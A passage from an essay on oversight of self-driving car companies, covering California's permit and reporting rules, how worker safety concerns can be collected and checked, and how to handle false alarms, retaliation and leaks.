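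Insiders see many events that never appear in crash reports. For example, Tesla's labellers in Utah could see on video when remote monitors took over its robotaxis in Austin. Such a takeover may reveal more about the software than a scrape in a car park does.

California checks more before a launch. Its DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deploying vehicles to the public. A company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. After the DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo on 21 November 2025, Waymo sent the commission a map of the area and the DMV's letter. A worker can therefore write to two agencies, but the commission could assume that the DMV has already checked the technology.

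Companies testing in California have had to report collisions within ten days and file yearly counts of the times a driver took over or the system switched itself off. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing those counts with reports on system failures, hard braking and stranded vehicles. That would be an improvement, because takeover counts depend heavily on what a company tells its drivers. A safety driver could tell the DMV about those instructions, which the counts don't show. These rules don't cover owners using FSD (Supervised), because California requires permits only for systems at Level 3 and above.

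A regulator that wants to know about staff doubts before a release has to ask for them. It could require the company to submit its safety case with an anonymous list of staff objections and the answers to them. It could then interview a random sample of workers to check whether the list is complete.

### False alarms, grudges and leaks

Most warnings will probably be wrong or trivial. Suppose one warning in 20 identifies a real fault. If a company grounded 50 cars for a day after every warning, it would lose 1,000 car-days to find that fault. If an engineer instead spent an hour replaying each reported event, finding the fault would take 20 hours. Companies should therefore start with quick checks and ground cars immediately only when the worst plausible outcome is severe. Waymo already considers the worst plausible severity when it sorts software bugs.

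Workers with grievances will use these channels too, but their claims may still be true. Richman reports, for example, Medrano's allegation that after Tesla fired him, it moved two team leads from Dallas to Houston to help his replacement. If staffing records confirm this, they would support his complaint about the workload, whatever his motives.

A written policy isn't enough to prevent retaliation. Aurora promises not to discipline anyone for submitting a concern, but a manager at any company can cite another reason for disciplining them, which is what Medrano alleges happened to him. A company could have someone outside the management chain compare what happens to people who report concerns with what happens to similar colleagues over the next year or two. If the people who reported concerns lose their jobs twice as often, the policy isn't working.

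Managers may also fear that a written list of doubts will end up in court or in a newspaper, and the publication of Miller's email about Uber gives them some reason to. But if they discuss a danger only by phone, they still know about it and have no record of having dealt with it. A good reporting system could even reduce leaks, because labellers could cite a clip's number instead of copying a customer's video, and would have less reason to call a journalist if they got a serious answer.

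Executives can reasonably argue against giving a labeller a veto on the grounds that they have wider data than any single worker, but they should still answer the labeller's concern. If a labeller reports that cars illegally pass school buses, the company should be able to count how many school buses its cars met and how many they passed illegally. If nobody can produce that count, the executives don't have wider data on that fault. Three failures in 10,000 encounters would show that the labeller's clips exaggerate how common the fault is, though the board might still decide that three is too many.
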